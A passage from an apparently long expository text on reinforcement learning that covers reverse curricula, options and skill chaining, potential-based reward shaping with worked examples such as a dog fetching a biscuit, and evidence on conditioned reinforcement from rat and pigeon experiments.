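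Ordinary training, which used starting points spread over the whole area around the goal, succeeded about 10% of the time at putting a ring on a peg and 2% at turning the key. In the ring task, about 14% of the test positions already had the ring on the peg, so the arm had learned little more than the final push. The reverse curriculum also learned to succeed from many distant positions. Random starts did badly here but help a lot in the formula, probably because each "step" in the formula is one choice from a short list, while lifting a ring over a peg takes many precise movements.

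The random movements must be able to get from the goal back to the places where the task normally starts. They can when the goal is a key in a lock, but not when it can't be undone, as when a dog has eaten a biscuit. Florensa and colleagues also assume that the program can put the agent in any state it chooses, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible with a real robot.

### Reverse curricula for language models

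Choosing the starting state is easy with a language model because the state is just the text so far. In *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, Xi, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave a model most of a correct solution and rewarded it for finishing with the right answer. They then gave it less and less of the solution, usually in five or six stages. Across eight reasoning tasks, their final method scored 4.1 points higher on average than ordinary reinforcement learning with the same 7-billion-parameter model.

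Strict backward order was only slightly better than ordinary training. The model's accuracy dropped sharply whenever training moved to an earlier starting point, perhaps because it had adapted too closely to the easy stages. The final method therefore mixes all the starting points throughout training. This mix resembles the random starts in the table more than the faster method of always starting at the last unlearned step. The formulas assume that practising one step does not disrupt what the agent has learned about the others. This holds for an agent that stores a separate value for each state, but often not for a neural network.

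The models had also learned from complete solutions before reinforcement learning began, so their chance of success from the start was much better than random. The 4.1-point improvement therefore doesn't measure how well a reverse curriculum finds a reward that the model would otherwise never reach. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) addresses that question more directly. Its method adapts how much of each solution the model sees, and the paper reports that models learned to solve problems on which both imitation and ordinary reinforcement learning had failed completely. On a test involving parity (whether a count is odd or even), models trained with Xi and colleagues' method learned much more slowly and generalised less well than those trained with the adaptive method.

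*Depth Before Breadth* (Du, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) addresses another weakness of these methods. An agent that practises only from states in a successful recording doesn't learn what to do after straying from it. Training therefore has a reverse stage and a forward stage. In the reverse stage, the starting point moves back along the recording until the agent can reliably do most training tasks from the beginning. In the forward stage, the agent always starts at the beginning, takes several actions of its own choosing, and then practises finishing the task from wherever it ends up.

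They also changed how the agent assigns credit. From each starting point, the agent makes eight short runs. From every different state *e* that these runs reach, it then tries twice to finish the task. The share of successes, V̂(*e*), is an estimate of how good that state is. The actions in a short run get credit according to how far this estimate is above or below the average for all eight runs:

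$$A(e) = \hat{V}(e) - \text{average of } \hat{V} \text{ over the eight runs}$$

Suppose four runs reach a state from which both attempts succeed, and the other four reach a state from which only one does. The average is 0.75, so the actions in the first four runs get a credit of 0.25 and those in the others get −0.25. Reaching a good state therefore strengthens the actions that led there, much as a conditioned reinforcer would, but the agent measures the state's value with new attempts instead of looking up a stored estimate. If every attempt fails, all the credits are zero and the agent learns nothing, so the reverse stage has to come first.

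Du and colleagues tested each part of the method on WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must find and buy a suitable product within 15 turns. The table gives results for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Reverse stage only | 68.8% |
| Reverse and forward stages | 74.7% |
| Both stages, with the new credit method in the reverse stage | 76.6% |
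| Both stages, with the new credit method in both | 80.2% |

For comparison, GRPO, a common method that gives every action in an attempt the same credit, reached 56.8%, a figure Du and colleagues took from earlier work. Repeated tests of their own trained model varied by about four points, so the difference between 74.7% and 76.6% may be due to chance. The overall gain of 11.4 points is more convincing.

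The experiment also showed the narrowing that made the Montezuma's Revenge agent fragile. The average number of different states that a group of eight runs reached fell from 4.1 to 2.2 during the reverse stage, then rose to 6.7 early in the forward stage. The method still needs a successful recording of each training task and a way to restart from intermediate states, so someone or something else has to find the first reward.

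### Options and skill chaining

A reverse curriculum trains a single policy for the whole task. Another approach is to train a separate skill for each part. In reinforcement learning, the usual formal description of a skill is an option, which Richard Sutton and colleagues introduced in 1999. An option ω has three parts:

$$\omega = (I_\omega, \pi_\omega, \beta_\omega)$$

The initiation set *I* contains the states in which the agent may start the skill. The policy π chooses actions while the skill is running, and the termination function β gives the probability that the skill ends in each state. For example, the dog's option for going to the cupboard could start anywhere in the hall, choose the steps of the walk, and end when the dog arrives. A higher-level policy, often called a controller, chooses between options instead of single actions.

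George Konidaris and Andrew Barto used options to build chains backwards in 2009, in a method known as skill chaining. The agent first learns a skill that reaches the goal. It also learns from which states this skill tends to succeed, and these states become the skill's initiation set. The agent then learns another skill whose target is any state in that set. If the skills are numbered from the goal backwards, skill *k* + 1 ends where skill *k* can begin:

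$$\beta_{k+1}(s) = 1 \quad \text{if } s \in I_k$$

The process repeats until a skill can begin at the agent's usual starting point. For the dog, one skill might be opening the cupboard and taking the biscuit from anywhere within reach of the rope. The next would be getting from the hall to within reach of the rope, and another would be getting from the garden to the hall. In 2020, Akhil Bagaria and Konidaris used deep neural networks to extend the method to tasks with many more state variables. Skill chaining doesn't shorten the search for the first reward, because the agent can't learn the last skill until it has reached the goal.

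### Subgoals and conditioned reinforcers

The target of a skill is a subgoal, an intermediate state that the agent is trained to reach for its own sake. Like a conditioned reinforcer, a subgoal rewards the agent for reaching a point on the way to the primary reward. But a skill ends when the agent reaches the subgoal, so nothing that happens afterwards affects the skill's return.

Splitting a long task into skills that each end at their own subgoal keeps the reward close. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 that is 100 steps away is worth only 0.006 at the start of the task. If ten skills cover ten steps each, and each earns a reward of 1 at its subgoal, that reward is worth 0.60 at the start of each skill. The agent also can't collect a skill's reward repeatedly by circling the subgoal, because the skill ends when the agent gets there.

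However, a simple subgoal reward treats every state in the target set as equally good. Suppose the dog can reach the rope from either side of the cupboard, but has to walk around the open door if it pulls from the left. If the skill is rewarded only for getting within reach of the rope, the dog will go to whichever side is nearer. A conditioned reinforcer would give the right-hand side a higher value because the biscuit follows sooner. Ward's reward threshold had the same weakness as the simple subgoal reward.

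When the biscuits run out, the closed cupboard no longer leads to food, and its learned value fades. But a skill with a fixed reward for reaching the cupboard still works as well as before, so the controller has to learn to stop choosing it.

Matthews and colleagues cite a theorem from 2017 that describes what an agent gains and loses by acting through options. Regret is the reward that an agent misses by not following the best policy from the beginning. If the agent makes *n* choices between options, which together last *T* steps, its regret is

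$$\text{Regret}(T) = \text{Regret}_{\text{options}}(n) + T\,(V^* - V^*_{\text{options}})$$

The first term on the right is the reward the agent loses while learning which options to choose. This is usually less than it would lose while learning single actions, since *n* is much smaller than *T*. The second term is the difference in reward between the best possible policy and the best policy the options allow. If the options are poor, the agent loses a little at every step, and further practice at choosing between them won't help. The dog that pulls the rope from the wrong side would still take the longer way round even if the controller chose perfectly.

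### Why hierarchy helps

The usual argument for dividing a policy into levels is that credit can then reach further back in time. A controller that chooses a new skill every 50 steps makes only 20 decisions in a 1,000-step task, so credit for a reward at the end passes back through far fewer decisions.

Another possible explanation, based on the formula *m*ˡ, is that skills make the first reward easier to find, regardless of how credit is assigned afterwards. A random search for a sequence of 12 actions, with ten behaviours to choose from at each step, would take about 10¹² attempts. If the agent already has ten skills and can complete the task by using three of them in the right order, a random search would take about 1,000 attempts.

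The NetHack experiments by Matthews and colleagues support this second explanation, because changing how far ahead the controller looked made little difference. The two-level agent also learned more slowly than simpler agents at first and overtook them only after about 5 billion of the 40 billion steps, which doesn't fit the common view that hierarchy reduces the experience an agent needs.

The agents also explored the dungeon differently. An ordinary PPO agent entered a side branch called the Gnomish Mines in fewer than half of its games, probably because it had learned to always go down and so never went back for an entrance it had missed. The two-level agent regularly visited both the mines and the deeper levels of the main dungeon. It also found another branch, which an agent can reach only by going back up, about twice as often as the next best agent.

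But some of this exploration came from the extra rewards, not from the agent's second level. When Matthews and colleagues gave the PPO agent a reward for going up, it too learned to return to earlier levels of the game and visited the mines far more often. Having two levels was also not enough by itself. When they added more rewards to an older two-level agent, whose controller can pick only one reward at a time, it got worse, while the new agent, which can mix rewards, generally improved.

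The experiment was also a fairly easy test of assigning credit over time, because the agent seldom had to wait long for its exploration reward. It could also enter single commands that covered many turns, such as resting for 99, and Matthews and colleagues acknowledge that this reduces the need for long-term credit assignment. A task with one reward after thousands of actions might give a different result.

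Exploration can't be the whole explanation either. The two-level policy that Park and colleagues trained on eight cubes beat a single policy, even though both only imitated fixed recordings, without exploring or estimating values. It may have done better because the right action is easier to learn when the target is nearby.

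## Paying a learned value as reward: loops and potential-based shaping

Reward shaping means adding extra reward to speed up learning. Unlike a reverse curriculum, it requires control only over the rewards, not over where the agent starts. One way to do it is to use a learned value to identify states that usually lead to the goal, and reward the agent for reaching them. But an agent that gets this value as a reward on every visit may never reach the goal.

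Suppose state A has a learned value of 0.9. The goal is next to it, pays 1 and ends the trial. The agent gets 0.9 every time it enters A, and it can step out to a neighbouring state and back again, so it can enter A on every second step. With γ = 0.95, the return from circling is

$$0.9 + 0.9\gamma^2 + 0.9\gamma^4 + \cdots = \frac{0.9}{1 - 0.95^2} \approx 9.2$$

The goal gives a reward of only 1. Even an agent that collects 0.9 on its way through A and then reaches the goal has a return of 1.85. Lowering the proxy reward doesn't help much, because circling gives a higher return for any proxy reward above about 0.10.

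Discounting lowered the network's estimates each time Ward's agent went around a loop without reward, so the agent did not stay stuck on a proxy. A fixed bonus stays the same however often the agent collects it. It is in effect another primary reward, which makes 9.2 the correct value of circling, so better learning only makes the agent circle more reliably.

### The bicycle agent

This happened in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), which used a form of SARSA to train an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In the first experiments, the agent was rewarded for riding towards the goal but not punished for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it collected reward on the half of each circle that led towards the goal and received no punishment on the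 other half.

In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) reduces the problem to four positions in a row with a goal at the end. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds 3 for each move to the right, moving right and then back gives a total reward of 2 − 1 = 1. Rewards are not discounted, so an agent that keeps doing this eventually collects more than the goal's reward.

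### Charging the agent for leaving

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several such failures to the same cause and proposed a remedy. The designer gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and the agent gets the discounted change in potential on top of its ordinary reward:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In the loop, let Φ be 0.9 for A and 0 for its neighbour. Entering A now adds 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 to the reward. Leaving A subtracts 0.9 one step later, which is also 0.855 after discounting, so the two cancel and the agent gains nothing by circling. In Klassen's row, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 still add 3 to each move to the right but also subtract 3 from each move back. The total reward for moving right and back is then −2, as it was before the designer added anything.

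Without the γ in the formula, the agent would get the plain difference Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*). It would gain 0.9 on entering A and lose only 0.855 in discounted terms on leaving. The agent would therefore earn 0.045 from each round trip and about 0.46 from circling forever.

### Why the best policy stays the same

Along a path from *s*₀ to *s*_T, almost all the potentials cancel:

$$\left[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\right] + \gamma\left[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\right] + \cdots + \gamma^{T-1}\left[\gamma\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_{T-1})\right] = -\Phi(s_0) + \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$$

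The potential of each state in between appears twice with the same discount, once with a plus sign when the agent arrives and once with a minus sign when it leaves, so the two terms cancel. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) uses this identity for a very short proof of the theorem. In a task that goes on forever, the term with *s*_T shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. That leaves −Φ(*s*₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

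Klassen gives a second proof that shows what happens to each action. It starts from the Bellman equation for the best possible action values, written Q\*:

$$Q^*(s,a) = E\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

Subtracting Φ(*s*) from both sides, then adding and subtracting γΦ(*s′*) on the right, gives

$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = E\left[r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'}\left(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\right)\right]$$

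This is the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with Q\* − Φ in place of Q\*. The optimal action values in the shaped task are therefore the old ones minus Φ(*s*). All actions in a state lose the same amount, so their order doesn't change. The same relation holds for any fixed policy, so a policy that was almost optimal before shaping is still almost optimal afterwards.

The shaping rewards around a loop don't always add up to zero. An agent that starts in A loses 0.9 by leaving and gets back a discounted 0.81 by returning, for a net loss of about 0.09. It loses 0.9 in total whether it circles forever or goes straight to a goal with a potential of zero. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) stresses that although individual steps in a loop can have positive shaping rewards, no policy can gain an advantage over the others by looping.

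### In what sense potentials are necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved that the potential form is necessary. Unless the designer knows something more about the task, any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, may make a worse policy optimal. Other extra rewards don't always do harm, but for any shaping reward that isn't based on a potential, some task exists in which an agent can exploit it (Brown University lecture slides, 2024).

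Suppose the dog gets a fixed reward for opening the cupboard. If the door stays open, the dog can collect this reward only once, on its way to the biscuit, so the reward is safe. If the door swings shut by itself, the dog can keep opening it for the reward and never eat the biscuit. A potential-based reward is safe in both cases.

A designer who knows more about the task can therefore use other rewards. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem by describing all the changes to the reward that preserve the best policies in a given task. Bahrpeyma reviews methods that correct curiosity bonuses, which reward an agent for finding something new. One of these methods, published in 2025, uses the agent's value estimates to adjust the bonus whenever the bonus would make a worse action look as good as the best one. In Montezuma's Revenge, the method kept the benefit of curiosity,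 while earlier corrections based on potentials did no better than exploring without a bonus. The method's guarantee assumes that training ends with stable policies.

### The end of a trial

Shaping subtracts a state's potential from the agent's reward when the agent leaves that state. If the trial ends there, the subtraction never happens, and the agent keeps the shaping reward it got for entering. Suppose that at the open cupboard the dog can either eat the biscuit, for a reward of 1, or go out into the garden, for no reward. Either choice ends the trial. If the garden has a potential of 2 and γ is 0.95, going out adds 1.9 to the shaping reward, so the dog will prefer the garden to the biscuit.

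The standard solution is to set the potential to zero wherever a trial can end. Klassen's row has a potential of 9 at the goal, which is harmless only because the task has a single end state and no discount. With a discount, the leftover term γᵀΦ(*s*_T) would depend on how long the agent took, so a positive final potential would encourage it to hurry and a negative one would encourage it to delay.

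Time limits cause the same problem. Most training programs stop a trial after a fixed number of steps, wherever the agent is. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that the last state then depends on the policy, so maximising the shaped return is no longer the same as maximising the original one. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) restores the guarantee by setting the potential to zero at the last step. A learned potential may not be zero there, so the programmer has to set it to zero.

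### Shaping as a head start

Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, a note first published in 2003, showed that an agent can get the same benefit without any extra reward. He compared two Q-learning agents. One starts with action values Q₀ and gets the shaping reward. The other gets no shaping reward but starts with Q₀(*s*,*a*) + Φ(*s*). Suppose that at some later moment the shaped agent's values are Q and the unshaped agent's are still higher by Φ, as they were at the start. After the next shared experience, the unshaped agent corrects its value by this error, multiplied by the learning rate:

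$$r + \gamma\left[\Phi(s') + \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right] - \left[\Phi(s) + Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here Φ(*s′*) is outside the maximum because it is the same for every action. The two potentials contribute γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*), which is the shaped agent's shaping reward. Both agents therefore make the same correction, and their values still differ by Φ(*s*) afterwards. The same argument applies to every later experience, so the difference never changes.

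To behave alike as well, the agents must choose actions based on the differences between action values. Greedy choice and softmax do this, but a fixed-threshold rule like the one in Ward's network does not. Wiewiora says the result extends to SARSA and eligibility traces. His proof is for agents that store a separate value for each state and action, and Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that the result holds for neural networks.

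The equivalence explains how shaping can help before the first primary reward. If the open cupboard starts with a value of 0.9, pulling the rope gains value the first time the dog does it, even if the dog has never had a biscuit. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that when the goal is distant, starting values below the true ones can make the search for it exponentially long, while starting values above them keep it much shorter if the environment is predictable. Because of the equivalence, a badly chosen potential can also greatly slow the agent's learning, even though it doesn't change which policy is best.

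### When the potential is a value function

If the potential is the agent's own value function V, the shaped reward is

$$r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

This is the TD error, so an actor-critic, which trains its actor on the TD error, uses potential-based shaping with a learned potential. Conditioned reinforcers in animal learning and shaping rewards in engineering lead to the same formula.

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, worked out this connection. If V is exactly right for the current policy, the average TD error after an action equals the action's advantage, which is how much better it is than what the policy usually does in that state. If V is wrong, the agent can reduce the resulting bias by also counting later TD errors:

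$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

Schulman and colleagues interpret λ as a second discount, which the agent applies after shaping. With λ = 1, the learned values cancel along the path as in the proof above, leaving the actual return minus V of the starting state. With λ = 0, the agent uses only the first TD error. The trade-off between noise and bias is the same as with eligibility traces.

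The best potential would be V\*, the value function of the best policy. By definition, V\*(*s*) is the highest average of *r* + γV\*(*s′*) that any action in *s* can achieve. Subtracting V\*(*s*) from an action's average gives its average shaped reward, which is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. The table shows this for the dog, with γ = 0.9. A dog that barks stays where it is.

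| State | V\* | Shaped reward for the right action | Shaped reward for barking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 0.81 | 0.9 × 0.90 − 0.81 = 0 | 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.81 = −0.081 |
| Closed cupboard | 0.90 | 0.9 × 1.00 − 0.90 = 0 | 0.9 × 0.90 − 0.90 = −0.090 |
| Open cupboard | 1.00 | 1 + 0 − 1.00 = 0 | 0.9 × 1.00 − 1.00 = −0.100 |

With these rewards, the dog doesn't need to look ahead. It would now learn the whole route under the immediate-reward rule, even though it never learned to pull the rope under that rule before.

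Anyone who knows V\* has already solved the task. *SUAF* (2026) describes the same difficulty for a given policy. Using the policy's exact value function as the potential removes the approximation error in its method, but that function has to be worked out first. In practice the potential is an estimate, and a better estimate lets the agent look less far ahead. *Truncated Horizon Policy Search* (2018) cites a theorem from Ng's dissertation that an agent with a potential close to V\* can use a lower discount factor and lose little. Bahrpeyma cites a related idea from 2003, the "reward horizon", the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward. When shaping makes this number small, learning time depends on the size of a critical part of the task rather than the whole task.

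However, an agent that looks only one step ahead needs a very accurate potential. If each potential can be wrong by up to ε, the comparison between two actions can be wrong by up to 2γε. In the hall, where the difference is 0.081, the dog still chooses correctly if each potential is off by less than about 0.045. In a chain with γ = 0.95, a wasted step 100 steps from the goal reduces the discounted return by only about 0.0003, so the potentials there would need to be accurate to within about 0.00016. Estimation error therefore still limits the length of a chain when the shaping uses a learned value function.

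Designers can sometimes do better by using what they know about the task. Klassen describes how Ng and colleagues tested this on a grid where each move cost 1 and went in the intended direction 80% of the time, and otherwise in a random one. Their potential was minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8 to allow for the failed moves. In a harder version, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. If *n* is the number of flags it already has and *t* is an estimate of how many steps it would take to go straight to the goal, the potential was

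$$\Phi(s) = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\,t$$

Each flag raises the potential by a fifth of *t*, so the agent gets a reward at every stage of the chain. It can't collect the reward for the same flag twice, because the state includes the number of flags it has.

A learned value can also come from observing others alone. *Perceptual Values from Observation* (2019) considers two ways to train an agent with such a value. Maximising the value directly may trap the agent in a mediocre state that the value function rates too highly. The alternative is to reward the agent with the discounted change in value, as Ng and colleagues proposed.

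### Potentials that change during learning

The proof assumes a fixed potential, but an agent's value estimates change as it learns. Suppose the agent enters A when A's potential is 0.9 and receives a reward of 0.855. While it is there, an update lowers the potential to 0.5. If the penalty for leaving is now only 0.5, or 0.475 after discounting, the agent gains 0.38 from the visit.

In 2012, Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed how to prevent this by recording when each potential applies:

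$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi_{t+1}(s') - \Phi_t(s)$$

When the agent arrives in a state, the state's current potential is added to its reward. When it leaves, the same amount is subtracted, even if the potential has since changed. The terms then cancel as before and leave −Φ₀(*s*₀). Bahrpeyma lists three conditions. In a task that never ends, the potentials must stay within fixed bounds. In one that ends, the final potential must not depend on the agent's last action. The agent must also know each potential when it is used.

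The last condition is a problem for agents that store past experiences and learn from them again later, as DQN does. If the program updates the potential of the state the agent enters but keeps the old value for the state it leaves, the terms no longer cancel. It can update both, but then the agent faces a new shaped task after every update. Each of these tasks has the same best policy as the original, but the theorem doesn't show that an agent will learn well while the tasks keep changing. Bahrpeyma also argues that the guarantee is weaker when the potential is based on the agent's own estimates, because it then applies to a larger task whose states include the contents of the agent's memory, and doesn't automatically carry over to the original task.

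Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found a mistake in a published method of this kind. The method was meant to turn any advice into a safe potential, for example "+1 for moving right or down" on a grid. It learns a second value function Φ for states and actions, using the advice with its sign reversed as the reward. Once Φ has settled, it satisfies

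$$\Phi(s,a) = -R_{\text{advice}}(s,a) + \gamma\,\Phi(s',a')$$

on average. Rearranging this shows that the shaping reward, γΦ(*s′*,*a′*) − Φ(*s*,*a*), equals the advice itself. The agent ends up with the full advice as an ordinary reward, and bad advice can change which policy is best.

The terms still cancel along the path, but they leave Φ(*s*,*a*), which differs from one action to another. Starting Φ at zero was meant to avoid this, but the remaining term is the value of Φ when the agent acts, and by then it is no longer zero. Behboudian and colleagues derived a correction that made the method safe, but the corrected method no longer sped up learning. Their alternative leaves the reward unchanged and biases the agent's choice of actions towards the advice at first, then gradually reduces the bias to zero. In their experiments, this sped up learning when the advice was good, and the agent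 still found the best policy when the advice was bad.

In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) set the potential to the agent's current value estimate multiplied by a number η. They proved that the values converge if η is between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). For γ = 0.99, the upper limit is about 0.005. They then tested values of η from 0.5 to 10 with DQN on 40 Atari games and got the best overall results at about 2, roughly 400 times the proven limit. The median score rose from 45% to 60% of human performance. With the best η for each game, scores improved by more than 10% in 21 games and got worse in 6.

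These results are encouraging but may overstate the benefit of shaping. Choosing the best of six settings for each game favours the shaped agent. Adamczyk and colleagues also show that, for simple TD learning of state values, their method is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by 1 + η and dividing the rewards by the same number. Setting η = 2 therefore effectively triples the learning rate. DQN's updates differ somewhat, but all the agents had the same nominal learning rate, so part of the improvement may have come from faster updates. The method also can't help an agent whose values are all zero find its first reward, because the shaping reward is zero too.

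### Constant shifts

In theory, adding the same constant to every potential doesn't change the best policy, as long as potentials stay at zero where trials end. But it does change the individual rewards. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, add *b*/(γ − 1) to the potential of every state except the end states, which adds *b* to the reward at every step except the last.

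An agent learns by comparing what it gets with what it expected. If all action values start at Q₀, the first attempt at an action raises its value only if the shaped reward is above (1 − γ)Q₀. Even a perfect potential can therefore fail with the wrong starting values. Müller and Kudenko used V\* as the potential on a 25-by-25 grid, where the right action always has a shaped reward of zero. With starting values of 0, the agent quickly learned a good route. With starting values of −1 or 1, it did not learn one within 100,000 steps. At −1, even a wrong action turns out better than expected, so the agent tends to repeat whatever it tried first. At 1, every action turns out worse than expected, so the agent has to try them all many times.

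They fix this by setting *b* = (1 − γ)Q₀ − *r*, where *r* is the ordinary reward for a step. In Mountain Car, a standard test task, a car must swing back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. Each step has a reward of −1, so *b* should be about 1, which with γ = 0.99 means lowering every potential by 100. Müller and Kudenko trained DQN agents with a potential that rose with the car's speed. The agents solved the task reliably only with *b* = 0 or *b* = 1, and *b* = 1 gave the best policies.

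The shift can cause problems at the end of a trial. In a grid task with a reward of −1 per step and γ = 0.95, the recommended shift for starting values of 0 lowers every potential by 20 except in states where a trial ends. Any move that ends the trial therefore earns an extra 20, even if the trial ends only because time runs out. In some runs the agent learned the route quickly, but in others it kept returning to the place where an earlier trial had timed out. Going to the goal was still the best policy, but the agents in those runs didn't find it during training.

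Müller and Kudenko also discuss a limitation that no constant can fix: with positive potentials, a small improvement can have a negative shaping reward. If γ is 0.95, moving from a potential of 0.90 to one of 0.94 gives a shaping reward of 0.893 − 0.90 = −0.007. The shaping reward is negative unless the potential rises by a factor of at least 1/γ. V\* rises by exactly this factor at each step along the best route to a single reward at the end, which is why every right action in the dog's table has a shaped reward of zero. Müller and Kudenko recommend potentials that grow exponentially, so that even small steps forward have a positive shaping reward.

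### Rewards learned across tasks

An agent that faces many related tasks can learn a shaping reward on some of them and use it on others. Konidaris, Scheidwasser and Barto showed that an agent could learn a "portable" shaping function from a sequence of tasks with common features. *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019) combined this approach with potentials. According to Adamczyk and colleagues, later work in this line uses V\* as the potential across several tasks. The agent does not need to solve a new task first, because it estimates V\* from tasks it has already learned.

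Other methods don't restrict the learned reward to potentials. They use meta-learning, in which one learning process adjusts another. An inner loop trains the policy, with parameters θ, on the task reward plus a learned reward *F* with parameters η. An outer loop then changes η to improve how well the trained policy does on the task reward alone:

$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\,\nabla_\theta J(\theta;\, r + F_\eta), \qquad \eta \leftarrow \eta + \kappa\,\nabla_\eta J(\theta';\, r)$$

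Here *J* is the expected return, ∇ is the direction in which it rises fastest, and α and κ are learning rates. In 2020, Zeyu Zheng and colleagues used an outer loop that covered an agent's whole lifetime, so the learned reward could also encourage exploration whose benefits come only much later. Bahrpeyma's review includes more recent methods that learn how strongly to weight a designer's shaping reward, or that have a language model write and revise the reward's code. Researchers have since applied rewards for progress to language-model agents.

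*Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, by Sorg, Singh and Lewis, starts from the observation that a reward other than the true one can lead to better results when an agent is limited in its ability to achieve its goals. An agent that can look only one step ahead will never walk to the cupboard for a biscuit unless walking there has its own reward. An agent with unlimited foresight and enough experience would need only the biscuit as a reward. Such limits are also why potential-based shaping can help at all, since it changes how a limited agent learns without changing which policy is best.

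A meta-learned reward that isn't potential-based has no such guarantee. The outer loop corrects a reward that makes agents circle only if they circle during meta-training. If cupboard doors always stay open in the training tasks, a fixed reward for opening them will produce good results, and the outer loop will get no signal to change it. In a kitchen where the door swings shut, an agent with the same reward could keep opening it and never eat.

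## Evidence from animals and from dopamine

The dog in the kitchen learns exactly as its equations specify. To test whether real animals learn the same way, experimenters have to separate the effect of a signal from the effect of the food it predicts. Most use the logic of Skinner's click test, in which an animal must learn a new action that produces only the signal.

### Pressing a lever to hear a sound

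Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum (2017), in *Preconditioned cues have no value*, ran this test with 37 rats. For four days, the rats heard two sounds, B and D, twelve times a day each. B was followed by two sugar pellets and D by nothing. The experimenters then removed the food tray and added two levers, one that played B for two seconds and one that played D for the same time. The rats pressed the lever for B more, although no food was available.

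The same experiments tested whether a signal one step further back can also become rewarding. In second-order conditioning, an animal first learns that one signal predicts food, and then a new signal is presented before the first. Fifteen of the rats learned that B predicted food and then heard a third sound, A, just before B. This happened twelve times, without food. The rats later pressed for A about as readily as for B, even though A had never come directly before food.

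The other 22 rats had the same training in a different order. They first heard A followed by B, and later got pellets after B. *Higher-Order Conditioning and Dopamine* (Seitz, Blaisdell and Sharpe, 2021) describes this procedure, called sensory preconditioning, as the other common way to study such learning. These rats pressed for B but not for A.

The chaining model predicts both results. Each time A comes before B, A's learned value moves towards the value that B has at that moment. B already had value during these pairings in the first group, but in the second group it gained value only after the rats had stopped hearing A.

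But the model can't explain what the second group did next. With the food tray back in place, these rats spent more time at it during A than during a control sound. They had apparently learned that A leads to B and could combine this with what they learned later, that B leads to food. An agent that stores only *v* and *w* couldn't do this, because it has no record of which state follows which. The rats seem to have had both stored values and some kind of map, but in this experiment only the stored values made them work for a sound.

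Rats also differ in how strongly a signal rewards them. In *Sensitivity to food and cocaine cues are independent traits*, about 1,500 rats could poke their noses into a hole to bring out a lever that had earlier signalled food. The lever generally reinforced the nose-poking, but most strongly in "sign-trackers", rats that tend to approach the signal instead of the place where the food arrives.

### Long chains in pigeons

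A chained schedule tests several steps at once. Each step, or link, has its own signal, and completing it produces the signal for the next. *Migratory Sleeplessness in the White-Crowned Sparrow* describes training sparrows on such a schedule. Three keys lit up together, and the bird had to peck the correct one. A correct peck changed the colour of the keys, which was the cue for the next peck, and the last correct peck produced seed. A mistake turned the lights off for five seconds. The researchers began with a single peck, added a second once the birds had mastered it, and then added a third.

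In 1958, Lewis Gollub trained pigeons on chains of up to five links. In every link but the last, the first peck after a fixed time changed the key's colour. In the last link, it produced food. The pigeons pecked steadily near the end of the chain but paused for long periods in the first links, and in the longest chains they sometimes almost stopped. Roger Kelleher and Gollub reviewed this and related work in 1962.

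Discounting would help explain the weak early links, since the first signal is the furthest from food, but another result suggests that low value isn't the only cause. When the key stayed the same colour throughout, with the same timing and the same number of required pecks, the pigeons pecked more in the early part of the sequence. If each change of colour had only added some reward, removing the changes should have reduced pecking. The pigeons may instead have learned that the first colour meant food was a long way off.

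But later links do affect earlier ones. *Dynamic Interactions between Induction and Reinforcement in the Organization of Behavior* discusses animals that appeared to have learned to lick a spout and then press a lever. When experimenters took away the chance to press, the animals licked less for a while. If the two actions had only competed for the animals' time, licking should have increased.

### How much closer the signal brings the food

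Edmund Fantino proposed in 1969 that a signal's power to reinforce depends on how much it shortens the expected wait for food. He tested this delay-reduction hypothesis with pigeons that could peck at two keys. Pecking either key occasionally produced that key's own signal, after which the pigeon had to wait for food. If *T* is the average time to food from the start of the choice period, and *t*_A and *t*_B are the average times to food from the start of each signal, the predicted share of pecks on key A is

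$$\frac{R_A}{R_A + R_B} = \frac{T - t_A}{(T - t_A) + (T - t_B)}$$

Here *R* is the number of pecks on each key during the choice period. If one signal comes with a wait longer than *T*, the hypothesis predicts that the pigeon will peck only the other key.

Suppose food comes 30 seconds after signal A and 90 seconds after signal B, and the pigeon gets each signal equally often. The prediction then depends on how long the pigeon usually has to peck before either signal appears:

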